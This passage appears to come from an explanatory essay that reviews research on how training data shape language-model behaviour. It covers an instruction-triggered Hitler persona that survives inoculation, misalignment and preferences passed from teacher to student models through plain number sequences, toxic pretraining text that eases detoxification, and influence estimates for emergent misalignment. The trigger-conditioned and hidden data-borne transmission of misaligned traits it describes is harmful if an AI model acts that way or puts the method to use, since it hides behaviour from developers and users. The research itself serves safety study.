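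Inoculation can leave the behaviour in place under other conditions. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that contained 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. In a particular answer format, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers when tested without that instruction, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when it was included. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" led models to give the name at substantial rates.

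### A preference carried by numbers

In the cases so far, a careful reader could see the flawed code or the odd tastes in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case with no such visible signs. They call the effect *subliminal learning* and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data".

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment:

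1. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1, the teacher, to prefer owls.
2. The teacher produced training data that consisted only of numbers, with no reference to owls.
3. They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made the student misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. In a related case from Clarke and colleagues' experiments, number lists made a model answer in German.

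Like "insecure code", the label "number sequences" covers data with different effects. But with number sequences, reading the data more carefully wouldn't help, because the effect also depends on the student and occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model.

Nobody has fully explained the mechanism, but a toy model shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. It outputs a + b, and its score for owls is a. Raising a to 2 creates a teacher that outputs 3. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to output 3 will adjust both weights equally, ending with a = b = 1.5. Its score for owls rises from 1 to 1.5, although it trained only to output 3. In a different model, whose score for owls is a − b, the same training would leave the score at 0.

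In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, compares the result to a class in underwater basket weaving taught by a professor addicted to drinking and gambling, where some students end up with the same addictions. The analogy conveys how odd the result is but omits the shared starting point, since students don't begin the class as copies of their professor.

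Cloud and colleagues note that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is unclear how more complex ones might spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter limits in models with public weights. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the *rank*. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

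The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

The student also had to receive the same background instruction in testing as in training. The table shows how often a rank-32 Qwen student named wolves after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Without the training, it named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

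| Instruction during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" | Tested with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1% | 96% | 13% |
| None | 2% | 19% | 16% |

Fine-tuning on the same numbers can therefore produce a model that nearly always names wolves or one that almost never does. How the data affect the trait depends on the starting model, the fine-tuning method and the instruction.

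The paper's title is broader than its evidence supports, though. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the effect has the same limits in those models.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to detoxify

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, reasonably expecting that a model trained on less of it will produce less of it. But in 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering most kinds of question.

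In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens after post-training. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They varied the 4chan share of the data from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each share.

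They then measured the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100 and tried several ways of reducing it. One was *steering*, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as the model generates text. The table gives the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
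|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on sample responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Here the label "toxic" was accurate, but whether the data made the model more or less toxic depended on later treatment. Adding the 4chan posts raised the toxicity score by about 8 points in the untreated model and lowered it by about 11 in the model trained on pairs of responses. "Toxic text makes models more toxic" is true of these models only at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they included text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining.

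Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the results for strong steering are less impressive than they look. Strong steering raised the toxic-data model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84 per cent increase in perplexity, compared with a 32 per cent increase in the clean model. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the toxic-data model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the strongly steered clean model. Its ToxiGen score was much better, at 8.2 against 19.8, but it did slightly worse on a second set of prompts designed to provoke toxic continuations, at 14.3 against 13.3.

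Training on pairs of responses provides better evidence. After this training, the clean model scored 29.7 on the second set of prompts and the model with 10 per cent toxic data scored 13.0, while their losses were nearly the same.

Li and colleagues think that toxic text helps a model represent toxicity separately from other concepts. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for some harmless concept, steering away from one also disturbs the other. When the overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is 0.8, a shift of 10 units along the first is also a shift of 8 units along the second, compared with 2 units when the overlap is 0.2. They found that the overlap for a rare feature fell as they added more data about it, in a much smaller network trained on artificial sequences.

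The evidence for this explanation in Olmo-1B itself is indirect. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25 per cent toxic data than in the one trained only on clean data.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up about 10 per cent of the data, and it rose again above that share. Li and colleagues don't present 10 per cent as a general recommendation. Developers would need to find the best share for their own models, which are far larger than Olmo-1B and go through much more post-training.

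### Better labels

All of this is consistent with explaining a model's behaviour by its training data. In most of these experiments, the researchers changed only the training text and the model's behaviour changed, so the text was a cause. A crude description of the text failed to explain the behaviour, but a finer one might succeed.

There is good evidence that finer labels help. The label "insecure code that nobody asked for" predicts a model's answers to plain questions much better than "insecure code" does. Wang and colleagues distinguished obviously wrong advice from subtly wrong advice, and found that models trained on the obvious errors gave absurd or satirical answers more often. An inoculation prompt also labels the data, and Tan and colleagues found that accurate prompts changed what the model learned while the placebo did not.

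But so far, researchers have introduced finer labels only after surprising results. They distinguished requested from unrequested flaws because they already suspected that intent mattered, and the out-of-tune recorder solos then showed that visible harm wasn't necessary. For subliminal learning, a finer label needs information that isn't in the text and can only be obtained by running the models. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the trait is transmitted through the few places in the data where the biased teacher and an ordinary model would have predicted different digits. Excluding those places from training eliminated the effect.

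### Measuring each example's influence

Researchers can estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour instead of labelling the examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a later and larger model in the same series as Olmo-1B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

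The estimate compares two directions in which the weights could move. One is the direction that would make misaligned answers more likely, and the other is the direction in which training on a particular example pushes the weights. In the standard formula,

influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

a gradient lists how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights so as to reduce the loss. An example has a high influence if training on it moves the weights towards misaligned answers.

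Paulo and colleagues checked the estimates by removing a fifth of the examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each choice of which examples to remove. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
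| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

All these examples are bad career advice, and each reduced dataset has the same number of them. The label and the count therefore predict the same result in every row after the first, but the results vary by about 15 points. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the examples, the rate was about 40 points higher with the most influential tenth than with the least influential. Some of the difference may arise because the model learns the bad advice itself less thoroughly from low-influence examples.

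Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, in *Concept Influence* (2026), also ranked examples by influence and checked the ranking by retraining. Their datasets included insecure code and bad medical advice, and they too found that some examples within a category harmed the model more than others.

A method can label data accurately without being good at finding which examples cause a model's behaviour. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the influence estimate. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

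Measured influence is a real improvement, then, but it explains less than a good label would. It is like a list of the shades Sophie the pigeon pecks at, written by someone who doesn't have the word "red". Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did. The researchers found no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

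The estimates also don't measure how examples act in combination. Training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, which couldn't happen if each example added a fixed amount of misalignment.

The estimates also don't transfer well from one model to another. The rankings of the examples had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A developer who switches base models would have to measure influence again.

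The coarse label did better in this respect. Paulo and colleagues tested models from three families, and all of them became misaligned after training on bad advice. The label "bad advice" was therefore enough to predict misalignment in every model, though not how large the effect would be. Influence predicted differences in the size of the effect, but it worked best for the model on which they had measured it.
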